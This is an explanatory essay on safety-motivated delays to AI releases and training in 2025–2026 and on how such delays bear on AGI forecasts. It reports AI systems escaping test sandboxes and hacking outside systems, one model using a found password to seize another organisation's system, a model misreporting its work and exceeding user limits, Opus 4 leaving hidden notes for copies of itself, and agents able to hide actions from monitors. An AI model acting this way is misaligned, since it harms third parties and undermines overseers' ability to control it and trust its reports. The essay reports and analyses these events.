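| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August to 3 September 2026 | 27 days | Security, and possible Critical cyber ability | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's "Model 2" | August 2026, no end date | Open | No plans for external release | Anthropic |
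| GPT-6.1 Astra | Due in October 2026, shelved 28 September | No release; successor on 17 November | Alignment: honesty and staying within its authority | OpenAI; Wall Street Journal |
| Newer Anthropic models, general release | Announced 30 November 2026, no end date | Open | Misuse classifiers below standard | Anthropic |
| An Anthropic model, full internal use | Announced 30 November 2026 | Not stated | More testing, monitoring and controls | Anthropic |
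| OpenAI: training of models meant for release | Summer 2026 | Two weeks | Containment after the Hugging Face incident | OpenAI |
| Anthropic: training of unreleased models | Summer 2026 | Several weeks | Unauthorised actions by models in tests | Anthropic |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October 2026 | 11 days | A gap in network restrictions | OpenAI |
| Anthropic: pre-training of its next base model | November 2026 to January 2027 | At least six weeks | Protection against theft, and alignment | Anthropic |

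### From seven months to a few days

OpenAI said in its launch announcement for GPT-4 that it had spent six months aligning the model, and in the system card that it had spent eight months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration. The eight-month figure covers more work, which probably explains most of the difference. But GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 and launched on 14 March 2023, at most seven and a half months later. OpenAI may have counted August and March as whole months, or included research that it began before training ended.

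OpenAI was also doing product work during those months, including the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Microsoft put GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in February 2023, so some of the public was using the model five weeks before OpenAI launched it. OpenAI had asked forecasters how the timing of the launch might affect competition between developers. They predicted that waiting another six months would help slow the race, but OpenAI released the model in March.

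By April 2025, OpenAI was allowing much less time for testing. The Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups had only days to examine the newest models, and that some testers had less than a week for o3, a reasoning model. Testers had six months for GPT-4, and one said that some dangerous abilities were found only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Automation can shorten tests that a program can run and mark, but it helps less with finding dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

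That summer OpenAI twice postponed its open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). In June its chief executive, Sam Altman, delayed the launch until later in the summer because the research team had achieved something unexpected. On 11 July, a week before the new date, he postponed it again for more safety tests and said he didn't know how long they would take. He was cautious because nobody can recall weights once they are public, so the developer can't withdraw a faulty version as OpenAI had done with GPT-4o in April. OpenAI released the model on 5 August. Only the second postponement was for safety, so counting from June would overstate the safety delay.

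Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 without any visible delay. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the model was the first to trigger AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections in Anthropic's policy, because testers found that it might help novices build biological weapons. Anthropic had announced that level in September 2023, so it had 20 months to prepare. This is the table's best example of a developer finishing safety work in parallel with the model.

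Apollo Research, an outside institute, advised Anthropic against deploying an early version of Opus 4, which had tried to write self-spreading programs and leave hidden notes for later copies of itself. According to BNN Bloomberg's *New AI model left hidden notes for itself* (2025), Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, and Anthropic added safeguards and monitoring to the version it released. That work must have taken some time, but Anthropic had not announced a launch date, so public dates don't show whether it delayed the release.

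Anthropic had also loosened a condition. In its 2023 policy, it promised that before training an ASL-3 model, it would define the next level and include detailed tests to warn that a model was approaching it. Obsolete found that the policy in force when Opus 4 launched, updated eight days earlier, set broad thresholds for the next level but included no such tests. Anthropic called the 2023 version "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024. If Anthropic had kept its original promise, it might have had to delay Opus 4.

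### Two models with dangerous cyber skills

In October 2026 Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially but made AI safer, including the decision to hold back Mythos. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports him saying that Anthropic had its first "Mythos-class" models in February and made them generally available in June, after strengthening its protection against cyber misuse. In the meantime it gave access only to a few cyber-defence partners.

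The length of this delay depends on who was waiting. The public waited about four months from the time Mythos existed, or about two from April, when Anthropic announced it. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, notes that Mythos was the first model Anthropic had publicly judged too risky for public release. Anthropic's chosen partners hardly had to wait after the announcement, and an unauthorised group gained access to the model the same day, according to Tech Trenches.

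Holding a model back protects people only until someone else builds one like it. In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. The partners therefore had about six months, starting in April, to find and repair weaknesses before a foreign rival had a comparable tool. That head start was useful, but Anthropic could not have extended it by delaying Mythos longer on its own.

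In July 2026, OpenAI agents accidentally got out of their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents included a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. In response, OpenAI paused some training and slowed the release of its most advanced models that summer while it improved containment and monitoring.

GPT-6 Astra was not involved in the break-in, but it was the next model due for release. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the highest level of danger in its safety framework. It began the rollout on 3 September with a limited number of organisations, and paying subscribers were to follow within days. OpenAI also restricted what the public version can do, according to Стандарт's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес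 е на пазара*, a Bulgarian newspaper report. That version refuses advanced cyber tasks such as writing a working attack on a software flaw, and OpenAI planned to relax this gradually for vetted security specialists. Most users therefore waited about four weeks for the model, and there was no date for a wider release of its most dangerous skills.

The 27 days run from the first public warning to the first release. OpenAI had not published an earlier launch date, so the actual delay could be longer or shorter.

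### The case of GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra is the only model in the table that a company dropped from its release plans because of how the model behaved. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), OpenAI expected to build the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, where it would handle more complex tasks with less human help. The model was due in October, but OpenAI announced on 28 September that it would not release it.

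The model had improved in ways customers would have noticed. It was better at finishing complex tasks and less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, or stopping before the work is done. But it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was also worse at keeping to the limits users set. These two faults make each other worse, because a user can often undo an unauthorised action that the agent reports, but won't know to look for one it leaves out.

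OpenAI's Saachi Jain sees a trade-off between staying within scope and persisting past obstacles, CBS News reported. For example, suppose an agent meets an obstacle in each of 100 tasks and has permission to work around it in only 80. An agent that stops at every obstacle never exceeds its authority but abandons 80 tasks it could properly have finished, while one that always presses on finishes those 80 but exceeds its authority in the other 20. Training that only makes the agent more persistent will increase both the number of tasks it properly finishes and the number in which it exceeds its authority.

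To avoid the trade-off, the agent has to recognise which kind of obstacle it has met, or ask when it isn't sure. Asking every time would keep it safe but remove much of the benefit of an agent that works alone. A developer therefore can't fix the problem just by making the model more cautious, because customers would consider the result worse than what they had before.

The regression came only weeks after OpenAI had claimed progress on the same points. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, it said that the model was better at judging the limits of a task and made fewer misleading claims about its own abilities. A developer evidently can't assume that good behaviour in one version will survive the training that produces the next, and may have to repeat some of the safety work for each version.

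Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* treats the decision as a postponement, and later events partly support that reading. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI kept the same base model for later versions of GPT-6. It planned to look for the root cause of the faults and then use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. Customers who expected a new Astra in October got one between 17 and 47 days late, depending on which day in October OpenAI had planned to release it.

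The short gap suggests that OpenAI could correct the faults, or reduce them enough to meet its own standard, in about seven weeks. It is weaker evidence of how hard alignment is in general, because OpenAI both made the repairs and judged whether they were good enough. OpenAI may also have been working on GPT-6.2 well before it gave up on GPT-6.1.

The wait probably hurt OpenAI commercially. Mynavi News reports that after GPT-6 Astra launched, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook it on some coding tests, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed it on a general index from the research company Artificial Analysis. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 on that index at its launch, between Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Fable 5.2 at 65, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how GPT-6.1 would have scored.

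### Halts in training

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models that it meant to release. It halted training again after a research agent got past its network restrictions on 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI first stopped the affected training run, then paused training and other tool-using work for all its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October. That was 11 days after the second incident, though the wider pause may have started a little later.

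OpenAI used the time to block internet access and to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their own restricted environments. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites depend on. This is a good example of AI speeding up safety work, since human testers would probably have needed much longer. But no independent group has confirmed that 11 days was enough. On 22 October, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the fixes.

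*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic similarly paused training of unreleased models for several weeks in the summer, after two incidents. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its usual work. A pause like this lasts until the work is done, so its length is better evidence of how much work was needed than the length of a pause fixed in advance.

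The company later disclosed more detail in its prospectus. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that, according to the prospectus, four models reached real computer systems during test sessions of 10 to 34 hours, after an outside partner mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. One model, working on an impossible task, found a stored password and used it to take control of another organisation's system. Anthropic then suspended some cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments. Suspending evaluations can lengthen a safety delay, because the developer still needs the results before it can release the model.

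### What Anthropic announced in November

The six-week delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November applied to the start of pre-training for a future model, according to Amodei's essay. Many news reports described it as a delayed release. Johnson (2026), for example, wrote in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company was pausing the release of its latest model for six weeks. The essay separately describes two other delays. Anthropic had put the general release of some finished models on hold because its misuse classifiers were not good enough, and it had limited staff use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

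Starting training six weeks late may delay the release by less than six weeks. Anthropic could use the time to prepare safeguards that it would otherwise have had to build after training, and customers might then lose little or no time. They would lose none if something else, such as a shortage of computing power, would have held up the launch anyway. The hold on finished models, which has no end date, measures the safety delay more directly.

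Anthropic waits 14 days before it uses a new model for capabilities research, a policy Amodei calls an experiment. The wait doesn't apply to alignment, security or other safety work, so it should give safety researchers a short head start with each new model. But Tech Trenches notes that Amodei described no public log of how staff use the model during the two weeks.

Johnson reports that staff from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture now have "employee-like access" to Anthropic's models. These outsiders could in principle check whether the 14 days and the January date are real, but unless Anthropic lets them publish their findings, everyone else still has to rely on the company's own account.

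### How far to trust the dates

Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pre-training, as Tech Trenches points out, and outsiders won't see the day it starts either. A company could invent a delay by claiming it had planned to start earlier, or present an ordinary schedule slip as caution.

Anthropic probably didn't invent the delay, because it also reported one in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. It filed the prospectus on 26 October, five weeks before the essay. Even Tech Trenches accepts for this reason that Anthropic moved something. But the two accounts don't match exactly, because only Amodei gives alignment as a reason. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he also said no particular incident had prompted the decision. NDTV describes the delay in the prospectus as a pause in training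 that had already lasted more than a month, which doesn't fit a start date in November.

The prospectus also gives reason to doubt that Anthropic would accept much longer delays. In it, the company warned investors that pausing training could reduce its revenue and leave it behind its competitors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concludes from a close reading that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own, but will slow frontier development only if the whole industry does. He also thinks the document plays down how much the company would give up for safety. Prospectuses normally stress risks to investors' money, so some of this may be standard for such a document.

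It is hard to tell from Anthropic's share price what investors thought of the November delay. The shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay, according to WPXI, but funds that follow the MSCI stock indexes had to buy them that same day.

The lengths in the table also cover different periods, so their average would mean very little. GPT-4's seven months run from the end of training to release. The open-weight model's three weeks run from its planned launch to its actual one, and leave out the safety work OpenAI had done before the planned date. If OpenAI had spent three months testing that model before mid-July, its safety delay would be nearly four months when counted from the end of training, as GPT-4's was.

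Leaving out unfinished delays would make the average misleadingly short. Suppose two delays ended after three and five weeks, and a third has already lasted ten. Counting only the finished ones gives an average of four weeks. "Model 2" is one such unfinished case. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August it had no plans to release the model outside the company. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic later released it under another name, so they don't know whether the delay has ended.

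### Whether delays grew with capability

The delays don't lengthen steadily. GPT-4, by far the weakest of these models, had the longest one. GPT-6 Astra's public delay lasted 27 days, even though OpenAI rated it its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached the public 75 days after that. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that this model was also at the Critical level, and was OpenAI's first public model rated High for its ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI extended its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests, but crossing another threshold didn't lead to a long delay.

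GPT-4 and Mythos are the easiest pair to compare, because both delays run from roughly when the model existed to its general release. The delay was about seven months for GPT-4 and about four for Mythos. But AI was advancing faster by 2026. METR's time horizons doubled about every seven months over the longer period that includes GPT-4, and more recently about every four, so each delay lasted about one doubling. With only two cases this could easily be a coincidence, but it does mean that a shorter delay in 2026 isn't clear evidence of less caution.

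Delays have become much more common. The table lists ten delays and halts from 2026 and one from 2025. They also now happen at earlier stages. OpenAI held back GPT-4 and its open-weight model only at release, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped training runs, and Anthropic restricted its own staff. We would expect this if more capable models were dangerous before release as well as after it. However, some of the increase may be due to companies announcing more of their delays, since by autumn 2026 both had called for a slower pace and had good reason to announce every pause.

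The halts were still small. OpenAI's two halts lasted 25 days in total, or about 7% of the year, and each stopped only part of the company's training.

The causes changed as well. Misuse and theft account for most of the longer delays with a stated cause, and both have fairly clear remedies, such as a better classifier or stronger security. An alignment problem stopped only one release, and OpenAI first had to investigate what had gone wrong. If alignment problems become the usual cause of delays once AI reaches human level, the delays of 2026 may be a poor guide to later ones.

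### Whether anyone saw the delays coming

Most of these delays surprised even the companies. Altman postponed the open-weight model a week before its launch and could not say for how long. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra days before the month it was due. The summer halts followed break-ins that nobody had planned for, and a configuration error led to the September halt. OpenAI was still rewriting its safety framework when Astra reached the Critical level.

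Claude Opus 4 is the main exception, because Anthropic had named the danger and the level of protection more than a year in advance. It could do this because help with biological weapons is a specific threat that specialists can test for. Preparing in the same way would be harder for a fault like GPT-6.1 Astra's, which appeared as a side effect of an improvement OpenAI wanted.

Measuring a model's danger in advance is also becoming harder. In its August report on "Model 2", Anthropic said it was less confident in its risk assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered further gains in ability. If a company can't tell how much more capable its next model is, it will struggle to predict how much protection that model needs.

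By November both companies were warning of delays without saying how long they might last. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow future releases, according to NDTV Profit. Anthropic said it might delay or withhold models even at a commercial cost. Anthropic did give a date for its next base model, but Amodei said the company would extend the delay if its progress on safety and security was not good enough by January.

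## How the delay changes AGI forecasts

A forecast of deployment adds an uncertain delay to an uncertain date:

deployment date = capability date + safety delay

The capability date is when a human-level system first exists. The delay between that date and deployment depends on the kind of deployment. A forecast about AI research should use the delay before internal use, and a forecast about office work should use the delay before general release.

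### Why a small chance of a long delay matters

Suppose a forecaster gives a 55% chance of a 1.5-month delay, a 30% chance of an 18-month delay and a 15% chance of a ten-year delay. The numbers are illustrative, but the delays roughly match the main views: developers deploy almost at once, the remaining work is careful engineering, or alignment turns out to be very hard and everyone waits.

The median delay (the value with half the probability on either side) is 1.5 months, because the shortest delay has more than half the probability by itself. The mean, or average, is much longer:

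mean delay = 0.55 × 1.5 + 0.30 × 18 + 0.15 × 120 ≈ 24 months

The unlikely ten-year delay contributes 18 of those 24 months, so the mean depends mostly on the chance of that delay, which is the figure forecasters know least about. In this table, the chance of a short delay stays at 55% while the chance of a ten-year delay varies.

| Chance of 1.5 months | Chance of 18 months | Chance of 10 years | Median delay | Mean delay |
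|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 40% | 5% | 1.5 months | 14 months |
| 55% | 30% | 15% | 1.5 months | 2 years |
| 55% | 15% | 30% | 1.5 months | 3.3 years |

The median can change sharply, although it looks stable here. If the forecaster raises the probability of the ten-year delay to 30% by lowering the probability of the shortest delay to 40%, the median rises from 1.5 months to 18 months.

The mean has a different weakness, because it is infinite if there is even a 2% chance that nobody ever deploys the system. Individual models can go undeployed, as GPT-6.1 Astra did. A forecast is therefore more useful if it gives the chance of deployment by a certain date. If a human-level system exists at the start of 2030, the original example gives a 55% chance of deployment by March 2030 and 85% by the end of 2031, with the other 15% in 2040.

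The long delay matters more when the capability date is uncertain, even for the median deployment date. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the ten years from January 2027, which makes the median capability date January 2032. Adding the delay from the example moves the median deployment date to mid-2033, a shift of about 18 months, although the median delay is only 1.5 months. In every case with a ten-year delay, deployment comes after the end of 2036, so the probability of deployment takes longer to reach 50%.

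The effect is even larger for a real forecast. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord examines Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast of when an AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thought 2028 was the most likely year, but his median was 2030 and he gave about a 10% chance to dates more than 25 years away. By Ord's reading, the forecast implies a 63% chance that such a system exists before the presidential term that starts in January 2033. If we add the example's delay and interpolate linearly between the published figures, the chance of deployment by then falls to about 50%, and the median moves from 2030 to around the end of 2032.

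### Why the two dates are linked

That calculation treats the capability date and the delay as independent, but they are not, because researchers have less time to prepare if AGI arrives early. Suppose the necessary safety research will be finished in January 2032 whatever happens, and that a developer can wait at most six months because of competition.

| System first exists | Safety work left | Delay | Work unfinished at deployment |
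|---|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | 3 years | 6 months | 2.5 years |
| January 2031 | 1 year | 6 months | 6 months |
| January 2033 | None | None | None |

If developers waited until all the work was done, they would deploy in January 2032 in both of the first two cases, despite the different capability dates. If they waited at most six months, the earlier system would be deployed sooner, but with far more of the work undone. A forecaster who moves their AGI date two years earlier should therefore expect a much longer delay only if developers would be willing to wait that long.

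Rivals also make a very long delay less likely than the difficulty of alignment alone would suggest, because they catch up while a developer waits. A ten-year delay happens only if alignment takes that long and something makes every developer wait. If there is a 40% chance that alignment takes a decade and, in that case, a 25% chance that governments halt all the main developers, the chance of a ten-year delay is 10%. That leaves a 30% chance that alignment takes a decade but somebody deploys a system before anyone has learned to align it.

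Poor alignment can also push back the capability date itself. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters behind the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, thinks it plausible that alignment, along with models' ability to judge what is true, will become the bottleneck for automating coding. A company can't replace its engineers with agents that misreport their work, however well those agents code. Forecasts may therefore already include some of the delay from poor alignment as slower progress, and a forecaster who adds the whole safety delay on top would count that part twice.

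Adding a safety delay to a forecast based on past trends can count the same months twice. METR's chart of time horizons dates most models by their public release, so a forecast that extends the trend already includes the few months that developers have usually spent on testing. A forecaster would need to add only the delay beyond those months.

### What forecasters mean by AGI

The AI Futures Project used to be unclear about whether its forecasts included delays. Its supplementary materials implied that they allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but some of its forecasters explicitly assumed there would be none. In August it decided to forecast what would happen if progress went as fast as technically feasible, for example without government intervention. The group thinks this is more informative than guessing how likely each possible slowdown is. This approach also makes the forecast easier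 to combine with a separate estimate of the delay, as long as readers don't mistake the forecast for a prediction of when AGI will be in use.

One of the group's milestones is an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, while his colleague Eli Lifland moved his to mid-2030. A company could reach this milestone without releasing anything to the public.

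The forecasting website Metaculus has a question about the first "general AI system". To count, a single system must pass a long, demanding Turing test, assemble a complicated model car, and do well on tests of knowledge and programming. Its developers must also announce it publicly, but they don't have to release it.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, requires AGI to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute asks its panel of experts and skilled forecasters when most of them will agree that such a system exists, which doesn't require the system to be deployed. In practice, though, experts might not agree that a system meets this standard if they and their colleagues have never been able to use it.

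Ord's own forecast comes closer to including deployment. It is for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. AI could not double that rate unless people were using it for research. His median is 2038, with an 80% range of three to 100 years away.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Does it require deployment? |
|---|---|---|
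| AI Futures Project: automated coder | A leading company would give up its human engineers before its coding AI | Internal use, in practice |
| AI Futures Project: AGI | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | No |
| Metaculus: general AI | One announced system passes four kinds of test | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute: AGI | Most of the panel agrees that it exists | No |
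| Ord: transformative AI | AI doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | Yes, at least for research |

Adding the same safety delay to all five would be a mistake. It fits the AI Futures Project's AGI forecast best, and Ord's worst.

### Earlier attempts to include a delay

An entry to a 2023 forecasting essay contest estimated a 0.4% chance that by 2043 AI could do nearly all valuable work for less than $25 an hour. It reached this figure by multiplying the probabilities of ten necessary steps. Two of the steps covered delays, with a 70% chance that regulation would not derail progress and a 90% chance that delays caused by AI itself would not.

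Removing both steps raises that answer only to about 0.6%. Most of the pessimism came from other steps, such as the AI becoming cheap enough to run, which was given a 16% chance. The method also counts a delay only if it pushes AGI past the forecast's deadline, so a five-year delay changes the result if it moves AGI from 2040 to 2045, but not from 2030 to 2035. Critics objected that multiplying so many probabilities together leaves out the possibility that great success at one step could make up for failure at another.

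In *AI Timelines*, Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil (2023) debated when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Cotra's median estimate was 13 years, Kokotajlo's was four and Erdil's was 40. These estimates are for when AI could do the jobs, so a safety delay would add to the time before it was deployed, but the three did discuss why progress might take longer than expected.

Cotra had expected impressive products built on language models to appear about two years before they did. She attributed the delay to the many small problems people have to solve before anything works. Kokotajlo accepted that he had overestimated how eagerly companies would take the fastest route to AGI, and thought this pushed his forecast dates for AGI back by a few years. But he argued that much of the difficulty comes from making products for the general public, so AI would become useful sooner within the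 companies that develop it.

Erdil thought Kokotajlo allowed too little time for setbacks. He appealed to Hofstadter's law, a joke that everything takes longer than expected, even after allowing for Hofstadter's law. Kokotajlo replied that nobody halves the slope of a measured trend for this reason. His reply is a good defence of a capability forecast, because the trend already includes past setbacks. But it doesn't work for the safety delay of a human-level system, because no trend includes such a delay.

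*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025, includes a delay in one of its two endings. In the "slowdown" ending, the leading American company discovers that its best model is misaligned, shuts it down, and goes back to an earlier one. The company then builds new models whose reasoning people can read, and within months it has a superintelligence that does what its developers want. Space colonisation begins around the end of the decade, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

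The ending shows how a short delay could be enough, but it assumes that the repair works, and the scenario is unusually fast. "AI 2027" uses that year because it was Kokotajlo's most likely single year, though his median for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, had already moved to 2028 and others on the team had later dates.

### How people describe the difficulty

Forecasters need some view of how hard alignment is to estimate how likely short and long delays are. Anthropic described three scenarios in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) but declined to say which was true. In the optimistic scenario, existing methods such as training on human feedback are largely enough. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, safety is essentially unsolvable, and nobody should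 build or deploy very advanced AI.

Sammy Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, also from 2023, divides the same range more finely. At the lowest level, models are aligned by default. At slightly higher levels, developers need careful human feedback, then AI help with supervision. In the upper half, they need tools for reading a model's internals, then experiments on dangerous systems, then entirely new approaches. At level ten, alignment is impossible in practice.

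These scales are more useful than a single guess because they tie each level of difficulty to the methods that would work. If developers can show that a method has stopped working, they can rule out the levels at which it should have been enough. The upper levels are much harder to rule out. As Anthropic pointed out, a pessimistic world may look just like an optimistic one until AI becomes very powerful. If so, the good behaviour of today's models can't rule out the very long delays that account for most of the mean delay.

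A level of difficulty also doesn't translate directly into a number of years. The optimistic scenario probably means a short delay. The pessimistic one could mean a permanent ban, or no delay if developers don't realise which scenario they are in.

### How much time might be available

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, starts with how willing people are to wait. In 2025 he set out four plans for reducing the risk from misaligned AI, each suited to a different amount of political and corporate support.

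| Plan | Who supports waiting | Time available for safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | Major governments, through a strong international agreement | About 10 years |
| B | The US government, which helps American companies gain a larger lead | 1–3 years |
| C | The leading company, which spends much of its own lead on safety | 2–9 months |
| D | A few dozen people at most inside a company that doesn't take the risk very seriously | Little or none |

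The plans help explain the gap in the worked example. Moving from Plan C to Plan A means replacing a company's private decision with an international agreement, and there are few ways to get a delay of, say, five years without such an agreement. Amodei's "extra year or two" falls within Plan B.

Greenblatt also helped write the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario for a version of Plan A. In it, the United States and China agree to slow down, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction, so it is little evidence of how likely a ten-year delay is.

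The decade is for political and economic work as well as technical work. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a period in which people solve alignment, spread the technology's power widely and keep the process reversible. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the authors also want time for governments to make policy and deal with massive job losses. The economy grows extremely fast during the slowdown, which implies that very capable systems are already in use and that the public would not have to go without AI for ten years. The scenario therefore delays superintelligence for a long time, but delays the human-level systems that come before it much less.

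Commenters on the scenario disagreed about how much time such a deal could gain. One thought that tight limits on computing power could by themselves gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Another expected researchers to discover an algorithm so efficient that limits on large data centres would no longer matter, and also wanted restrictions on publishing research. Kokotajlo was open to restricting publication but worried that it would make the risks harder for the public to judge.

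### Bostrom's model of when to pause

A longer delay is not always better for the people living through it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares launching a superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. He calculates how long a society should wait if it wants to maximise the expected remaining lifespan of people alive today.

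He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left. A successful launch would cure ageing and most diseases, cutting the death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, at which people would live about 1,400 years on average. A failed launch would kill everyone. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, launching would give people a longer expected life at any risk of failure below about 97%.

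Waiting allows safety research to reduce the risk, but people continue to die in the meantime. Bostrom's formula for the best delay is:

best delay = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of catastrophe if the launch happened immediately. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ (1/40) and m₁ (1/1,400). If safety research removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year, then r = −ln(1 − g). A negative result means that waiting isn't worthwhile. The formula gives these delays:

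| Initial risk | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

When safety progress is very slow, it is usually better to launch at once, because waiting achieves so little. When progress is fast, the wait is fairly short because the work is soon done. Delays are longest when the initial risk is high and progress is slow but still useful.

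Under the model, the best time to launch comes when the risk is still far higher than a strict safety case would allow. If the risk falls by 10% a year, that time comes when the risk reaches about 19%. Another year of research would then cut the risk by about two percentage points, but the delay would lower people's chance of living to see a successful launch by about the same amount. If the risk instead starts at 20% and halves every year, the best wait by Bostrom's formula is 2.6 years, whereas getting the risk below 0.25% would take 6.3 years.

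These results depend heavily on whose interests count and how large the medical benefits are. Bostrom leaves future generations out of this analysis, and in 2003 he showed that including them can justify very long delays if the delays make extinction less likely. If a successful launch added only 20 years to people's lives instead of more than 1,300, the 2.6-year delay would grow to about 4.1 years.

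In a more detailed version, Bostrom separates the time until AGI exists from a deliberate pause before full deployment. He expects safety research to speed up sharply once researchers can study the real system and use it in their work. The fastest progress lasts weeks or months, fairly fast progress continues for about a year, and research then slows as the easier problems run out. He sums up the resulting advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Under these assumptions, the best pause is often months or a few years, and it can even be worth reaching AGI sooner to start the period of fast safety research earlier.

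MIRI would dispute Bostrom's most important assumption, that studying a system safely before it has a real chance to take control will bring rapid progress. That progress may not come if the worst faults appear only once the system has that chance. This would greatly weaken the case for a short pause and the case for hurrying to reach AGI.

Bostrom also considers the case where researchers don't know the initial risk and have to learn about it from tests. In his model, a system with an 80% risk of catastrophe fails each test 80% of the time. If the risk stayed the same, it would have less than a 1% chance of passing three tests, compared with 73% for a system with a 10% risk. But a system with a 20% risk would pass all three about half the time, so researchers can't reliably tell it from the 10% one after a few good results. The best plan is then a rule, such as launching after enough passes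 and continuing to work after failures, rather than a date fixed in advance, so a forecast of the delay should also change as the results come in.

The model calculates how long a society should wait, which may be longer than any developer can wait. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading company using up its lead to work on safety, partly because such a pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he estimates that current leads are only a few months, which is shorter than most of the delays in the table. Longer pauses would need government involvement, and he lists many ways such pauses could go wrong. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to pause again when it mattered. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, AI could also advance suddenly when the pause ended, leaving developers less time to correct mistakes.
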